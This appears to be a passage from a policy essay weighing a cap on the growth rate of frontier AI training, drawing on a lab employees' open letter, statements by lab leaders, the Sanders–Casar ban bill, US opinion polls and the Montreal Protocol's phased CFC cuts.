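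The number of signatures makes the open letter from frontier lab employees look like stronger evidence for a growth cap than it is. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. A signatory could want the tools and hope never to use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,095 signatures, about 4% of the 26,259 employees the signatories' companies have on LinkedIn, though a larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

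Many signatories also don't want AI to go slower than it does now. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. By that definition, a cap of 58% a year would be a brake, since training compute has been growing fivefold a year. The letter shows that some people inside the companies support preventing a sudden acceleration, but not that they would accept a cut in the current rate.

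### What their leaders say

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress without a halt. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. The leaders of four competing companies have rarely agreed so quickly on anything that might restrict them. Altman had already said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI to give society time to harden, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

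Trent draws a less flattering conclusion, that the word "frontier" in Amodei's slogan protects the leading companies from competitors. These companies may also have agreed easily because the essay set no number, and a company can praise a slower pace in general while objecting to any particular rate.

OpenAI doesn't rule out a stop. Lehane wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and says safety should come first if it requires slower growth in capabilities. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Both positions are closer to a conditional limit than to a growth cap, because the pace would depend on the safeguards.

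OpenAI's experience in August suggests that mild limits are easy to accept because the affected chips can be used for other work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company moved its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, while the amount for other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI therefore gave up little, but the restriction also barely reduced the total computing power in use.

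Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research. On the day Amodei announced it, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. They had fallen below their offering price the week before, so they might have recovered anyway. The reaction is also weak evidence of how investors would treat a legal cap that held down growth for years.

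### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter limit on September 23, 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans in advance and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

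The bill separates people who support pacing from people who support a stop. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance.

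But several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. At a September conference on the issue, Sanders appeared alongside Republicans such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A growth cap would not necessarily do better, because Congress has also struggled to agree on much less sweeping AI rules. Trump opposes slowing AI because China might gain an advantage, and that objection applies to a growth cap too. A milder design is much more likely to persuade people who are willing to slow down but worried about the downsides than people who think the United States is in a race it has to win.

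### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities of both parties said too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar results from February, when 63% said too quickly and 2% said too slowly. An Economist/YouGov poll reported in May put the share saying AI is moving too fast at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

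Someone who says AI is moving too fast might want a growth cap, a ban, or just fewer chatbots at work, so a government can't work out what to do from the answers to these questions.

Competition with China doesn't seem to change most people's minds. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll chose developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the September AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

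A few polls ask about stopping as well as slowing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits the goodwill argument. But the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, found majority support for both in a 2025 survey. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 37% of adults must have supported both, and apparently don't see slowing and pausing as rival policies.

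The most useful comparison comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Respondents chose between pairs of policies drawn from a set of three. The first was a ban, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research had proved that more powerful ones would be safe. The second was guardrails, which would require companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models. The third was no regulation of AI systems.

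| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |

Voters prefer guardrails to a ban by three to one. But these guardrails don't limit how fast AI develops, so the result doesn't show how many voters would prefer slower development to a ban.

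The survey also supports the fear that a mild policy can draw support away from a strong one. The ban gets 63% when the only alternative is no regulation, but 21% when voters can choose guardrails instead. If a growth cap drew voters away from a stop in the same way, campaigners for a stop would have good reason to keep it from becoming an option, though they might then end up with no limit.

Wording makes a large difference too. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. That is close to a conditional ban, but the statement didn't mention a ban or offer an alternative. A politician would probably find more support for a conditional limit by describing it this way than by calling it a ban.

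None of the polls or articles on pacing cited here compares support for a growth cap with support for a fixed ceiling, though an academic study may exist. Pollsters could test this directly by randomly splitting voters into two groups, describing a growth cap to one and a fixed ceiling to the other, with the same safety benefit and realistic delays, and asking whether they support it. To learn whether support lasts, pollsters would have to ask again after people had lived with a limit for several years, which nobody can do yet.

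Public support for a cap may depend as much on trust in the officials who set it as on the growth rate it allows. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either party. Officials who set a new growth rate every year would need to convince the public that they weren't favouring AI companies. That is an argument for a published schedule, whether the limit rises, falls or stays the same.

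### The ozone treaty

Governments have tightened a mild limit before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries were to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries got ten more years for each step.

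In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. The modest first agreement didn't prevent a stronger one, and countries kept to a schedule that required new cuts every few years. The treaty is therefore some evidence against two of the objections to gradual limits. It isn't evidence about whether a growth cap keeps more support than a freeze, because it began with a freeze.

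Those cuts were easier than cuts in training compute would be. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, so people kept their refrigerators, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. Under a falling compute ceiling, developers would have no safer substitute that gave customers the same improvements, unless alignment research produced one.

Countries also had less reason to cheat on the ozone treaty, since secretly making CFCs could earn them some money, while secretly training a much stronger AI might give them a military advantage. The treaty also gave countries a reason to join by restricting CFC trade with those that didn't. The United States and China could do something similar with AI chips, but each would still worry most about the other.

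Tonnes of CFCs were also a better unit to cap than FLOPs. A tonne of a particular CFC does the same damage whenever it is released, so a freeze in tonnes holds the yearly harm steady. The treaty weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, much as Nardo's footprint would weight training runs by the quality of their algorithms. Chemists can measure their weights once, but AI researchers would have to keep remeasuring theirs because a FLOP produces more capability each year.

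The treaty's voting rule would also be hard to copy. If the parties can't reach consensus on tighter cuts for a chemical the treaty already controls, a two-thirds majority that meets certain conditions can adopt them for all parties. The United States and China could each block a lower ceiling under MIRI's draft, and they would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI.
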